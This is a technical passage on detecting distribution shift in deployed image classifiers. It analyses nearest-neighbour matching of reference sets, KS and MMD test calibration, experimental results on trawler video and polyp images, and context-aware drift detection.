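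Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument for a temporary batch of familiar data, provided that the network's accuracy does not vary much between subgroups, but Koch and colleagues have the stronger argument when a hospital uses a system mainly on one subgroup for months. An investigation is a small burden compared with months of wrong diagnoses, and if the subgroup turns out not to be weak, the manufacturer can record the network's accuracy on it and stop the alarms. Koch and colleagues' tests cannot distinguish a weak subgroup from a strong one, and they acknowledge in their 2024 study that a shift need not lower performance. Tests for harm measure performance directly. For example, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first checks whether the network's performance has fallen unacceptably in any subgroup.

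Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues partly concede the point about subgroups in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*. They note that a network's correctness is guaranteed only for data distributed like its training and validation data, and they list differences between demographic groups among the causes of failure. Their accuracy formula also allows further branches, so an engineer who knew about the weak subgroup could give it its own accuracy of 70% and build a detector to recognise it.

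That solution requires labelled data from each subgroup and continued monitoring after deployment. *TRIAGE*, which is about assessing clinical AI, recommends monitoring subgroups separately because overall figures can stay stable while performance declines in a vulnerable group. In the example above, if accuracy in the subgroup fell from 70% to 50%, overall accuracy would drop by only one percentage point.

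A list of weak subgroups can also go out of date when developers retrain the network. In 2022, Koch and colleagues chose hospital 3 for their experiment because accuracy dropped there. In 2023, their network scored 92.5% on patches from hospital 3 and performed worst on those from hospital 4.

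## How comparing a batch with its nearest training samples removes false alarms

A detector would stop flagging biased batches if its reference set had the same bias as each batch. Roschewitz and colleagues resample the reference set to match the batch's class mix, but an engineer can't resample for a property that nobody recorded. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues instead use nearest-neighbour matching, which compares a batch only with the training samples whose encodings are closest to its own.

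### The first version

They developed the method on Njord, a collection of surveillance video from fishing trawlers, and presented it in January 2023. They had first tried a detector from *Failing Loudly* that runs KS tests on the encodings of a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that also keeps its encodings close to a simple normal distribution. The detector could not distinguish ordinary footage from footage with fog, darkness or other difficult conditions. In a plot of the encodings, the validation frames lay mostly inside the area that the training frames covered but filled only a small part of it, which suggested why the detector had failed.

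The new detector works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on the training images and store their encodings.
2. Reduce each encoding to two numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most.
3. Encode each new batch with the same autoencoder and reduce it along the same two directions.
4. Find the nearest training encodings to the images in the batch. These neighbours form the reference set.
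5. Run a KS test on each of the two columns. With the Bonferroni correction, flag the batch if either p-value is below 0.025.

The paper does not state how many neighbours each image gets, or what happens when two images share a neighbour. Both choices affect the false alarm rate.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use PCA because it makes the data easy to plot, saves computation, and leaves enough variation in each column for the test. But PCA can also remove the evidence of a shift, because it keeps the directions in which the training data vary most, and a new condition may show up in a direction in which they hardly vary. Suppose PCA drops a third direction, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training data. If a faulty sensor moves every image by 1.0 along that direction, the images shift by ten standard deviations, but the two remaining columns don't change.

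### The 2024 framework

In 2024, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues turned the selection step into a framework for various detectors that run statistical tests on a network's representation of the data. Each detector keeps its own test but compares the batch with the most similar training data instead of the whole training set. The researchers reported that this often eliminated false positives when the batch was a biased sample.

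A detector can select the neighbours using one measure and test the batch using another. For example, it could find the neighbours by their encodings and then compare the network's confidence on the batch with its confidence on the neighbours. If a cracked lens made the network less confident on the batch than on similar training images, the test could detect the difference.

Using confidence for both steps would make the detector almost useless. Confidence is a single number between 0 and 1, and a large training set has images at nearly every level that occurs in practice. For any batch, the detector would therefore find training images with almost the same confidence and report no difference. The bobcats in Sun and Lampert's experiment would go undetected, because some training images also get very high confidence.

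A detector that compares confidence also needs reference images that the network did not train on. In the 2025 experiments by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, the network for Office-Home correctly classified 98% of its training images but only 40% of the held-out test images from the same source. Such a network is probably more confident on its training images too, so comparing against them could make a batch of ordinary new images look shifted. However, a held-out reference set is usually much smaller, so the nearest neighbours are further away.

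### The new null hypothesis

The ordinary test asks whether the batch's distribution q equals the training distribution p. After matching, the null hypothesis is that q equals p within some region A of the training distribution:

q(x) = p(x) / P(A) for x in A, and 0 elsewhere,

where P(A) is the share of the training distribution inside the region. This is sample bias with w equal to 1 inside A and 0 outside it. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues call the new hypothesis stricter, but in effect it is more lenient, because many more batches satisfy it.

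The procedure accepts even more batches than this hypothesis allows. If 70% of the images in a batch show daytime, about 70% of their neighbours will too, even though the batch does not come from a single region. Matching can reproduce almost any w if the reference set has enough samples near every part of the batch. The detector therefore mainly checks whether the training data cover the batch.

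This method also handles conditions that are very rare in training. If fog appears in only one training image in a hundred thousand, a reference set of 10,000 images will probably contain none. The nearest neighbours of a foggy batch will then be images without fog, and the detector may flag the batch. This is reasonable even though the batch is formally a biased sample.

### An example with ten clusters

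Suppose that 10,000 training images form ten clusters of 1,000. In one column of the encodings, the first cluster's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the second's from 2 to 3, and so on up to the tenth's, from 18 to 19. A batch of 100 images comes from the fifth cluster, so its values lie between 8 and 9. As in the earlier example with ten classes, D against the whole training set is 0.5, far above the 5% threshold of about 0.14.

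With matching, the detector finds the nearest training image for each of the 100 images, and these neighbours also lie between 8 and 9. Both sets now contain 100 values, so the threshold rises to 1.358 × √(200/10,000), or about 0.19. D is about 0.02, because each neighbour has almost the same value as the image it was chosen for. If the neighbours were a random sample of the fifth cluster, D would average about 0.12.

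The table shows what happens to other batches of 100.

| Batch | D, whole training set | D, nearest neighbours | Flagged after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all clusters | about 0.09 | 0.02 or less | no |
| Fifth cluster only | 0.50 | about 0.02 | no |
| Fifth cluster, moved beyond all the clusters | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Fifth cluster, moved into the gap from 9 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
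| Fifth cluster, moved by 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | yes |
| Fifth cluster, moved onto the sixth | 0.50 | about 0.02 | no |
| New class that the encoder places inside the fifth cluster | 0.50 | about 0.02 | no |

When the batch lies beyond all the clusters, every image in it has the same nearest neighbour, the training image with the highest value. All 100 batch values are higher than that image's value, so D is 1. When the batch lies in the gap between the fifth and sixth clusters, the nearest neighbours of its lower half are at the top of the fifth cluster and those of its upper half are at the bottom of the sixth, so D is 0.5.

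The whole-set test flags every batch except the random one, and its D is 0.50 for both the harmless batch and four of the five shifted ones. Matching separates the harmless batch from three of the shifted ones but misses the other two.

### Which shifts matching can hide

Matching can detect a covariate shift that gives images encodings no training image has, as a cracked lens might. It can miss a shift that moves images from one familiar region of the encoding space to another. For example, underexposed daytime images may get the same encodings as night images from the training set. Missing this shift does no harm if the classifier handles them as well as real night images. But an autoencoder and a classifier respond to different properties of an image, so a frosted lens could give every picture the autoencoder encoding of an ordinary foggy scene while making the objects in it unrecognizable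 to the classifier.

Detecting semantic shifts depends even more on the encoder. A network trained to separate cats from dogs doesn't need to distinguish foxes from dogs, so it may place foxes inside the dog cluster. The detector then matches the foxes with dogs and accepts the batch. The whole-set test would have flagged it, but it would also have flagged a batch of dogs. If the encodings of foxes and dogs have the same distribution, both tests have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on such batches, because the whole-set test flags them all and the matched test accepts them all. The alarm that matching removes didn't distinguish foxes from dogs, but an operator who relied on it would still notice its absence.

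A shift that affects only part of a batch is also easy to miss. If a share s of the images lies beyond all the training data on one side and the rest are familiar, D after matching is about s. Ten fox images with unfamiliar encodings in a batch of 100 give a D of about 0.10, below the threshold of 0.19. With 100 such images in a batch of 1,000, D is the same but the threshold is 0.06, so the detector flags the batch.

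Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues note that batch detectors generally assume a batch is either all in-distribution or all out-of-distribution. They consider this reasonable for video but not for a cloud service, which may receive unrelated images from many users. When they simulated mixed batches, they estimated the network's accuracy better by judging each image separately than by using almost any larger batch size.

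The KS test is not ideal for finding the differences that remain after matching. According to DataEval's documentation, it is most sensitive near the centre of a distribution and less sensitive in the tails. Matching removes most differences inside the training data, so the remaining difference is often a group of images at its edge.

### Why the usual p-values no longer hold

The standard KS threshold assumes that the batch and the reference set are independent. Matching violates this assumption because the batch determines its own reference set, so the false alarm rate can be too low or too high.

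The real false alarm rate is too low when each image has a very close neighbour in the training data. In the example, a familiar batch gives a D of about 0.02 against a threshold of 0.19, so the rate is practically zero instead of 5%. Such a high threshold makes the detector less sensitive than it could be. A threshold of 0.05 would still accept the familiar batch and would detect the ten foxes.

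Shuffling, the usual way to set a threshold for the MMD, has the same problem. Before shuffling, each image and its near-copy are in different groups, which makes the two groups very similar. Shuffling puts many of these pairs in the same group, which makes the groups less alike. The original MMD is then smaller than most of the shuffled ones, and the detector rarely flags a familiar batch.

The false alarm rate can be too high when images in a batch share nearest neighbours. Suppose a batch of 100 images comes from a rare cluster with only 50 training images, and each image's neighbour is effectively a random one of the 50. The reference set has 100 rows but, on average, only about 43 different images. Because some repeat more than others, the rows carry as much information as about 34 independent images. The correct threshold would be about 0.27, so with the usual 0.19 the detector would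 flag around 30% of these harmless batches.

Removing the duplicates creates new problems. If a batch contains 90 trucks and 10 cars but the reference set has only 30 trucks, the matched set without duplicates has at most 30 trucks and 10 cars. The share of trucks then falls from 90% to 75%, the kind of difference matching was supposed to remove. A batch beyond all the clusters, which should be the easiest to detect, would keep only one neighbour. The smallest p-value a KS test can give for 100 values against one is 2/101, about 0.02, so after a Bonferroni correction for three or more columns, the test could never flag that batch.

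Nearly identical frames are particularly difficult for this comparison. For example, 100 consecutive frames of an empty street may be so similar that they all have the same nearest training image. In any column, that image's value splits the frames into those above it and those below it, so D is at least 0.5. If all the frames fall on the same side, D is 1, as it is for a batch beyond all the clusters. The KS test uses only the order of the values, so D is no lower when the neighbour is extremely close.

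Adding more neighbours does not solve this, because D is still about 0.5 if they lie evenly on both sides of the frames. The problem is that these frames have an effective sample size close to one. Taking frames further apart in time helps if the scene changes.

### Neighbours in many dimensions

The nearest neighbour may not be close when the encodings have many dimensions. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 training images fills a cube evenly. A smaller cube that contains one image on average has sides 1,000^(−1/d) times as long, where d is the number of dimensions. Its sides are 0.1% of the cluster's width in one dimension, 3% in two, 50% in ten and 81% in 32. In 32 dimensions, an image's nearest neighbour is therefore not much closer than any other image in the cluster. Real encodings usually vary in fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the effect is weaker in practice.

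Using distant neighbours makes the matched set more like a random sample of the cluster. D then rises towards the 0.12 expected by chance, and the usual threshold becomes more accurate. But the matching also becomes less precise. For example, a batch of trucks photographed at night may be matched with trucks of which only 80% were photographed at night. If one column separates night from day, D is 0.20 and the detector raises a false alarm.

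The neighbours also tend to lie closer to the centre of the cluster than the images they match, because an image on the outskirts has most of the training data on its inner side. If this makes the neighbours' standard deviation 20% smaller in a column of normally distributed values, the gap is about 0.05. That is below the threshold for a batch of 100 images but exceeds it once the batch reaches around 1,300.

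In the trawler results, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the detector of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues wrongly flagged 0.1% of batches of 100 but between 8% and 16% of batches of 500 or more. Very close matches between the validation frames and their nearest training samples would explain the low rate. The higher rates suggest a small systematic difference between the two, detectable only in the larger batches.

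Testing one column at a time can also miss a large shift in all directions. Suppose the encodings have 100 independent, normally distributed columns and noise increases the standard deviation of each by half. The images are then about 50% further from the centre than the training images, which puts practically all of them outside the training data. Yet if the neighbours keep the original spread, the gap in each column is only about 0.10, which is too small to detect with a batch of 100.

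An engineer can detect this shift by recording how far held-out images usually are from their nearest training images and checking whether the batch's distances are larger. Slides by the Qatar Computing Research Institute (2024) list the distribution of distances to the k-th nearest neighbour as a way to detect whether a classifier's training data were a biased sample of the data it receives in use. The same check would help with the empty street, where the distances are small even though D is large.

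### Setting a threshold on biased batches

Since the standard formula is unreliable, an engineer can measure how the matched statistic behaves on batches that are biased but familiar:

1. Set aside in-distribution data that are in neither the network's training data nor the reference set.
2. Divide them into batches that resemble those expected in use, such as windows of consecutive frames or images from a single class.
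3. Run the complete procedure on each batch, including the search for neighbours, and record the largest D in any column.
4. Choose the threshold that 5% of the batches exceed.
5. Check the resulting false alarm rate on further biased batches.

This works without a formula for the statistic's distribution, because the matching affects the calibration batches and the later ones in the same way. A 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 calibration batches. If a new familiar batch is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest D. With 199 calibration batches, the threshold is the tenth-largest value, which is less sensitive to a single unusual batch.

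*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses a similar cut-off. Its detector, Detectron, compares a batch with in-distribution samples that the network has not seen, and reports a shift at the 5% significance level if it rejects more of the batch than the cut-off allows.

How well the calibration works depends on how accurately the engineer guesses the bias in future batches. A threshold set with single-class batches may be too low for a batch from one rare subgroup, where many images share a few neighbours, and so cause false alarms. Calibrating on the most extreme batches avoids these false alarms but makes the detector less sensitive. If those batches include the empty street, where D can be 1, the threshold may be so high that the detector never flags anything.

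An engineer could also choose the threshold that best separates familiar batches from examples of shifted ones. However, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) found in *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction* that the best threshold for one type and severity of shift does not necessarily suit others. A threshold based only on familiar batches does not depend on which shifted examples the engineer has, although its detection rate still varies between shifts.

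Splitting the batch makes the ordinary p-values more trustworthy, because the images being tested are no longer used to select their own reference set. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* also splits its data, using one part to choose what to test and the rest to run the test. For matching, the neighbours of 50 randomly chosen images would be compared with the other 50 images. The test would be less sensitive, because the threshold is 0.27 for two sets of 50 instead of 0.19. Splitting also doesn't correct for neighbours that are far away or shared by many images.

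### Choosing the encoder and the number of neighbours

An encoder suits this method if it encodes unfamiliar images far from familiar ones. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.knn* notes that contrastive pre-training can improve a nearest-neighbour detector. This trains a network to give similar encodings to altered versions of the same image and different encodings to different images. It could separate foxes from dogs even if no label distinguishes them. It may also spread the familiar images over more dimensions, which makes close neighbours harder to find.

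The number of neighbours per image, k, determines how closely the reference set follows the batch. With k = 1, the reference set can be almost a copy of the batch. If k equals the size of the training set, every image selects all the training data, and the method becomes the ordinary test. Values in between make the reference set smoother and reduce the influence of any single training image.

The size of the rarest class limits k. If a class has 50 training images and k is 100, at least half the neighbours of each image in that class come from other classes. If those neighbours all lie on one side of the batch's values in some column, D is at least 0.5 and the false alarm returns. A larger k also makes the standard threshold look more precise than it is, because the formula treats the neighbours of one image as independent samples, which they are not. With k = 5, for example, a batch of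 100 has a reference set of 500 rows, and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.15.

### Search cost and memory

Bar-Shalom and colleagues call a detector "lazy" if every decision requires a computation over the whole reference set. Nearest-neighbour matching is lazy because a simple search compares every image in the batch with every stored training encoding. For 100 images and 10,000 encodings, the search computes a million distances.

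Even so, matching can reduce computation if the test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a batch of 100 images, using 100 neighbours instead of all 10,000 training images shrinks the similarity matrix from about 102 million entries to 40,000. Finding the neighbours adds only a million distance calculations.

Memory can be a bigger problem. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 network encodes each as 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, the encodings take up about 10.5 gigabytes, which is a lot for a camera or a drone. Using PCA to reduce each encoding to two numbers shrinks the total to about 10 megabytes and makes the search much faster, but it may discard the direction in which a shift occurs.

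Storing fewer training images also saves memory and time, but it removes rare conditions first. If 50 images in a million show snow, a random subset of 10,000 will often contain none, and the detector may flag snow as unfamiliar. An approximate search, which examines only the most promising candidates, keeps all the images available. It may return the second- or third-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest, which should matter little if the engineer used the same search during calibration.

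Whenever developers retrain the encoder, they have to encode the reference set again and recalibrate the threshold. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors at set intervals. They also note that developers of existing monitors have generally paid little attention to execution time and resource use, so an engineer with a strict time limit would have to measure how long matching takes on the actual device.

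## What matching changed in experiments on covariate and semantic shift

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues developed nearest-neighbour matching for fishing-trawler videos and first tested it on them. They knew of no other public collection of such footage, so they looked through the videos and made a shifted test set from frames with fog, darkness or other difficult light and weather. They split the remaining frames into training and validation sets. They also used a separate test set from the organisers of the competition they had entered.

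They then trained 40 networks, ten in each of four sizes, to find objects in the frames. Accuracy fell most on the difficult frames and less, but still significantly, on the organisers' test set. They therefore counted an alarm on either set as correct and an alarm on validation frames as false.

### Results on the trawler footage

For each batch size, they drew 1,000 random batches from each of the three sets and ran the matched detector on them at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

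| Images per batch | Validation batches accepted | Difficult batches flagged | Organisers' test batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 89.3% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 83.6% | 100% | 6.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.0% | 100% | 43.9% |
| 2,000 | 87.9% | 100% | 86.7% |
| 2,500 | 91.9% | 100% | 99.9% |

With batches of 100 images, the detector missed almost all of the fog and darkness, and its balanced accuracy on the difficult footage was 0.53, close to chance. With 500 images, its balanced accuracy was 0.95. Larger batches hardly improved it further, because the detector was already catching nearly everything and the remaining errors were false alarms.

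The organisers' test set was much harder to detect. With batches of 500 and 1,000 images, the detector flagged it less often than it flagged the familiar validation frames, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The detector needed about 2,000 images to become useful on this set, even though the networks had already lost accuracy on it.

The thresholds indicate how large the two shifts were. If each image has one neighbour, the KS threshold for two columns is about 1.48 × √(2/n), which is 0.21 for 100 images, 0.09 for 500 and 0.05 for 1,500. Difficult batches rarely exceeded the threshold at 100 images and almost always exceeded it at 500, so their KS statistic D was usually between 0.09 and 0.21. The organisers' test batches exceeded the threshold at 1,500 images a little less than half the time, so their typical D was about 0.05. The number of images needed to detect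 a shift grows with the inverse square of its size, so a shift a third as large needs nine times as many images.

### The dip at 1,000 images

The share of validation batches accepted fell to 83.6% at 1,000 images and then recovered. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues do not discuss this drop. It is too large to be due to chance, since a share estimated from 1,000 independent batches has a standard error of only about one percentage point.

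A small, constant difference between the validation frames and their neighbours would not produce this pattern either. Such a difference is detected more often in larger batches, so acceptance would keep falling as batch size grew.

Two effects could explain it. The validation frames fill only a small part of the space that the training frames cover, so the more of them a batch contains, the more often they share neighbours. Shared neighbours make the usual threshold too low, which would produce false alarms starting at batches of 500 images. The recovery could come from drawing batches repeatedly from one limited set. If the validation set had 3,000 frames, for example, any two batches of 2,500 frames drawn without repeats would have at least 2,000 in common. The batches would all resemble the whole validation set, and if that set passed the test, most of them would too.

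If this explanation is right, the recovery is an artefact of the experiment. A camera at sea keeps recording new footage, so its large batches would not converge on a set that happens to pass. For large batches in deployment, 83.6% may therefore be a better estimate than 91.9%.

(The averages printed below the study's results contain a slip. The three figures for 1,000 images average 0.633, but the printed average is 0.776, which is the correct value for 1,500 images.)

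### How much of the improvement came from matching

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues write that their detector considerably outperformed competing methods, but they give figures only for their own. Without detection and false alarm rates for the detector that failed before they added matching, readers cannot calculate the size of the improvement.

They also made two changes at once, adding matching and using PCA to reduce each encoding to two numbers. Matching was still probably responsible for most of the accepted validation batches. The validation frames were crowded together even in the two PCA columns, so an ordinary KS test on those columns would probably have flagged any large batch of them. PCA may also have helped by reducing the number of columns and so lowering the Bonferroni-corrected threshold.

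The batches in this experiment were less biased than those a camera would produce. A random batch of 500 validation frames draws from all the scenes in the validation set, whereas 500 consecutive frames may show one stretch of deck under the same sky. The experiment therefore tested the bias of a held-out set as a whole, not the stronger bias of a single time window, where many frames have the same few neighbours.

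Large batches also take time to collect. The training set used one frame in 25. If a camera recorded 25 frames per second and the detector also used one frame in 25, a batch of 500 would take about eight minutes to fill and a batch of 2,500 about 42 minutes. Using every frame would fill the smaller batch in 20 seconds, but with nearly identical images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that a shift may end before the detector has enough samples.

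### Gains across detectors and kinds of shift

In 2024, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested matching on various detectors under both covariate and semantic shifts. They found that detectors based on statistical tests of a network's representation tend to fail under sample bias. Matching made these detectors more stable and typically raised their balanced accuracy by between 0.1 and 0.2. It also often eliminated false positives under bias.

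These results are the best evidence for the method, because the improvement appears with more than one detector and more than one kind of shift. But very different changes in the two error rates can produce a gain in balanced accuracy, as the three invented cases in the table illustrate.

| Case | Detection rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
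|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms, same detection | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.30, 0 | 0.80, 0.95 |
| Far fewer false alarms, much less detection | 1.00, 0.40 | 0.90, 0 | 0.55, 0.70 |
| Random batches with little bias | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.05, 0 | 0.925, 0.90 |

The first two cases both have a gain of 0.15, well inside the typical range. Matching removes false alarms in the first case without making the detector miss more shifts, but in the second the detector goes from flagging almost everything to missing most shifts.

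If the detection rate stays the same, a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 means that the false-positive rate fell by 0.2 to 0.4. A detector that flagged 90% of biased batches before matching and none afterwards would gain 0.45. So where the gain was only 0.1 to 0.2, either the false-positive rate started well below 90% or matching removed some correct detections along with the false alarms.

Matching is likely to lower the detection rate somewhat. Part of the detection rate without matching was accidental, because a test that flags every biased batch also flags those that contain a shift. Very close neighbours also make the threshold too strict, which can hide small shifts.

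Balanced accuracy can rise because a detector raises fewer false alarms on familiar classes, so a higher score on semantic shifts does not by itself show that the matched detectors recognized new classes as well as before. This matters most for semantic shift because a network may treat a new class as part of a familiar one.

Matching also helps little when batches are close to random. If the false-positive rate is already 0.05, eliminating it adds only 0.025 to the balanced accuracy. A fall of more than five percentage points in the detection rate would outweigh that gain, as in the third case.

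### When fewer false alarms are worth missed shifts

In a 2025 study, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues put costs on this trade-off for networks that outline polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A correct automatic result costs $635 per patient. Calling in a doctor costs $1,955 if the network was right and $1,905 if it was wrong. An error that the detector misses costs $6,735. The researchers based these figures largely on American data and intend them as an illustration.

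An unnecessary alarm therefore adds $1,320 and a missed error adds $4,830, so one missed error costs as much as about 3.7 unnecessary alarms.

Suppose the second case in the table applied to 1,000 patients, and that the network was wrong on every shifted image and right on every familiar one. With ten shifted images, matching would prevent 891 unnecessary alarms and miss six more errors, which would save about $1.18 million and cost about $29,000. With 500 shifted images, it would save $594,000 and cost about $1.45 million. The savings equal the costs when shifted images make up about 29% of the total. Matching is therefore a good choice where shifts are rare, even if it weakens detection considerably, but a poor one where they are common, as in a clinic that has just bought an unfamiliar type of endoscope.

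### How detectors without matching performed

The 2025 study, which Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues published in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in 2026, did not use matching. It compared six standard detectors on five collections of images. Three of the detectors are the energy, the maximum softmax probability and the distance to the nearest training encoding. The other three measure different signs of unfamiliarity:

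- Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes.
- GradNorm measures how strongly small changes to the network's parameters would change that entropy.
- Typicality measures how improbable an image is according to a separate network that has learned to model the training images.

The table gives their balanced accuracies. Office-31 contains 4,110 pictures in 31 classes, divided by camera type, and the polyp images come from several medical centres with different equipment.

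| Images | Nearest neighbour | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Entropy | GradNorm | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| NICO++ | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Office-31 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Office-Home | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Polyps | 0.75 | not given | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

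No detector was best on all five collections. Typicality performed best on Office-31 but was close to chance on the other four. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used the best detector for each collection in their later analyses, but an engineer can make that choice only with examples of the future shifts.

The nearest-neighbour distance had the highest average, about 0.75. Like matching, it checks whether the training data contain something similar to the new image. Its good results on the camera traps and Office-31 suggest that the encodings there separate familiar images from shifted ones well enough for matching to work. On Office-Home, where it scored 0.54, a matched test on the same encodings would probably have done poorly too.

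All five collections test covariate shift, since each keeps the same classes and changes the setting, style, camera or hospital. They provide no evidence on semantic shift.

### Batches that mix familiar and shifted images

To simulate a deployed network, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues built streams of batches with 1, 8, 16, 32 or 64 images. In the main experiments, each batch was either entirely in-distribution or entirely out-of-distribution. When they mixed the two kinds of images within a batch, their estimates of the network's accuracy became much worse.

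One reason is dilution, the effect that hid ten unfamiliar fox images in a batch of 100 in an earlier example. If a share f of a batch is shifted and the rest has near-copies in the reference set, then

F_batch(z) − F_matched(z) ≈ f × (F_shifted(z) − F_neighbours(z)),

where F_shifted is the cumulative distribution of the shifted images and F_neighbours that of their nearest training images. The difference in brackets is never more than 1, so D is at most about f. With one neighbour per image, a test on a single column cannot flag a batch of 64 unless about 24% of it is shifted, or a batch of 16 unless about half of it is.

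Most shifts do not reach this limit. Suppose a completely foggy batch of trawler frames has a D of 0.15, which is within the range suggested by the results above. The two-column threshold falls to 0.15 at about 195 images. Halving the share of foggy frames halves D and quadruples the number of images needed for the threshold to fall to D. If half the frames are foggy, D is 0.075 and the threshold reaches it at about 780 images. If a tenth are foggy, it takes about 19,500 images.

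Detectors that average scores have the same weakness. In the earlier example, where a change in lighting lowers confidence by half a standard deviation, a detector catches about 99% of batches of 64 when every image is affected, but about 26% when only a quarter are. Detection rates in *Failing Loudly* also fell sharply when only a tenth of the images were altered.

The other reason is that the detector labels each batch as a whole. The method for estimating accuracy counts flagged batches and treats each as completely shifted. For example, the camera-trap network is 91% accurate on familiar photographs and 31% accurate on shifted ones. Suppose a detector flags a batch of 64 exactly when at least 24% of it is shifted. If a tenth of every batch is shifted, the detector flags nothing and the estimate is 91%, but the true accuracy is 85%. If half of every batch is shifted, the detector flags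 everything and the estimate is 31%, but the true accuracy is 61%.

Judging images one at a time avoids both problems, even with a weak detector. For example, if a detector catches 80% of shifted images and wrongly flags 20% of familiar ones, and a tenth of the images are shifted, it flags 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% of all images. Correcting for the detector's errors gives (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, the true share. This may be why judging images separately worked better in the experiments.

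But a detector is less sensitive when it scores single images instead of batches, and matching requires a batch. Matching therefore suits streams in which neighbouring images share the same conditions, as in video. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues advise against using batches when it is unclear how uniform they are.

Even video produces mixed batches whenever conditions change. Suppose a trawler sails into fog while its detector checks the latest 500 frames, recorded at one frame per second. If D is 0.15 for a completely foggy batch and the threshold is 0.094, about 62% of the frames have to be foggy before the alarm sounds. The network will by then have been working in fog for a little over five minutes.

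### From verdicts to degrees of shift

The trawler results also led Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues to question whether detectors should give only a yes-or-no verdict. The organisers' test set was harder to detect than the foggy frames but harmed performance less, so they suggested a detector could use its p-value to estimate how severe a shift is. This would require a fixed batch size, since the p-value for the same shift shrinks as the batch grows.

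In 2025, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues followed up the idea by using other detector scores to predict the loss, the measure of error that a network minimizes during training. They found that these scores were often fairly strongly related to the loss. They fitted a simple statistical model to artificially altered images and used it to predict the loss under real shifts. On one set of polyp images, the average error was 5%, which corresponds to an error of 0.03 in the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1.

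Torpmann-Hagen's thesis, *Runtime Verification and Evaluation of Visual Deep Learning Systems under Distributional Shift*, covers methods for holding back doubtful predictions, measuring performance continuously and estimating risk. He was due to defend it on 20 February 2026. In UiT's summary, a distributional shift includes any rise in the share of data with properties that the network has not learned to handle. This suits matching better than the formal definition in the 2025 study, under which even a batch of familiar trucks is a shift.

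### Replication

Only Torpmann-Hagen's group appears to have published experiments on matching, but other researchers have examined the statistical tests that matching builds on. When Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in *Failing Loudly*, their detection rates differed from the originals by an average of 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the method. The largest differences were about 0.14, for KS tests on random projections. The small number of values that D can take may explain the difference with ten images, but Pullu and colleagues have no full explanation for the difference with 1,000.

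Those differences are about as large as the typical gain from matching. Comparing gains directly would be more reliable, because running a detector with and without matching on the same batches cancels some of the variation between laboratories. But the comparison has to include biased batches of familiar data as well as shifted batches, and most existing experiments include only shifted ones.

Almansour and Tonguz already have much of what an independent test would need. They could measure how many false alarms matching removes on windows of held-out aerial photographs from a single class of their training collection, and how many detections it loses on their existing windows from the other two collections.

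The detailed results so far all concern images, so a test on another kind of data would be just as useful. In the Trendyol table, every method flagged one unaltered stretch of daytime traffic. If the reference sample contains enough rows from similar hours, matching should accept that stretch. Columns that resemble ID numbers could prevent this by making rows look far apart for reasons unrelated to the traffic. An engineer would have to remove or encode those columns before searching for neighbours.

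## Other corrections: conditioning on context and testing for harm

Nearest-neighbour matching treats any batch as harmless if its encodings resemble some part of the training data. An engineer who knows why a batch differs from the training data can specify the reason instead. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) let the user name a context, such as the time of day, that is allowed to change between the training data and the batch. Their test raises an alarm only for differences that the change in context does not explain.

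One example is a network that classifies animals photographed by day and by night. The detector should accept a night batch of only wolves and owls, even though the training set also includes daytime photos. It should reject a daytime batch that contains owls, because owls belong with the night photos. Matching could accept the daytime batch if the encoder placed all owls together regardless of lighting.

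### The hypothesis and the statistic

Every image has an encoding s and a context c. The ordinary null hypothesis is that encodings have the same distribution in the reference set and in deployment. The context-aware hypothesis is

P_batch(s | c) = P_ref(s | c) for every context c that occurs in the batch.

The midsummer batch from the earlier example, with 70% daytime images instead of 50%, satisfies this if the context is day or night, because its images look like other images from the same context.

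The hypothesis holds for a biased sample if the selection weight w depends only on the context, because w is then constant within each context and cancels out. If w also depends on something else, a difference remains, and a large enough batch will reveal it.

Cobb and Van Looveren suggest several contexts, including the weather, the proportions of known subgroups and the network's own predictions. The predictions are convenient because they require no extra records.

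Let U(c) be the squared MMD between reference and batch encodings that share the context c. The test statistic is the average of U(c) over the contexts in the batch. If U is 0 by day and 0.08 at night, and 30% of the batch is nighttime data, the statistic is 0.024.

When the context is a continuous quantity such as the time, hardly any two images share it exactly. The method therefore uses a second kernel to measure the similarity of contexts, and weights each image by how close its context is to c. For a reference set of n images, the weights are

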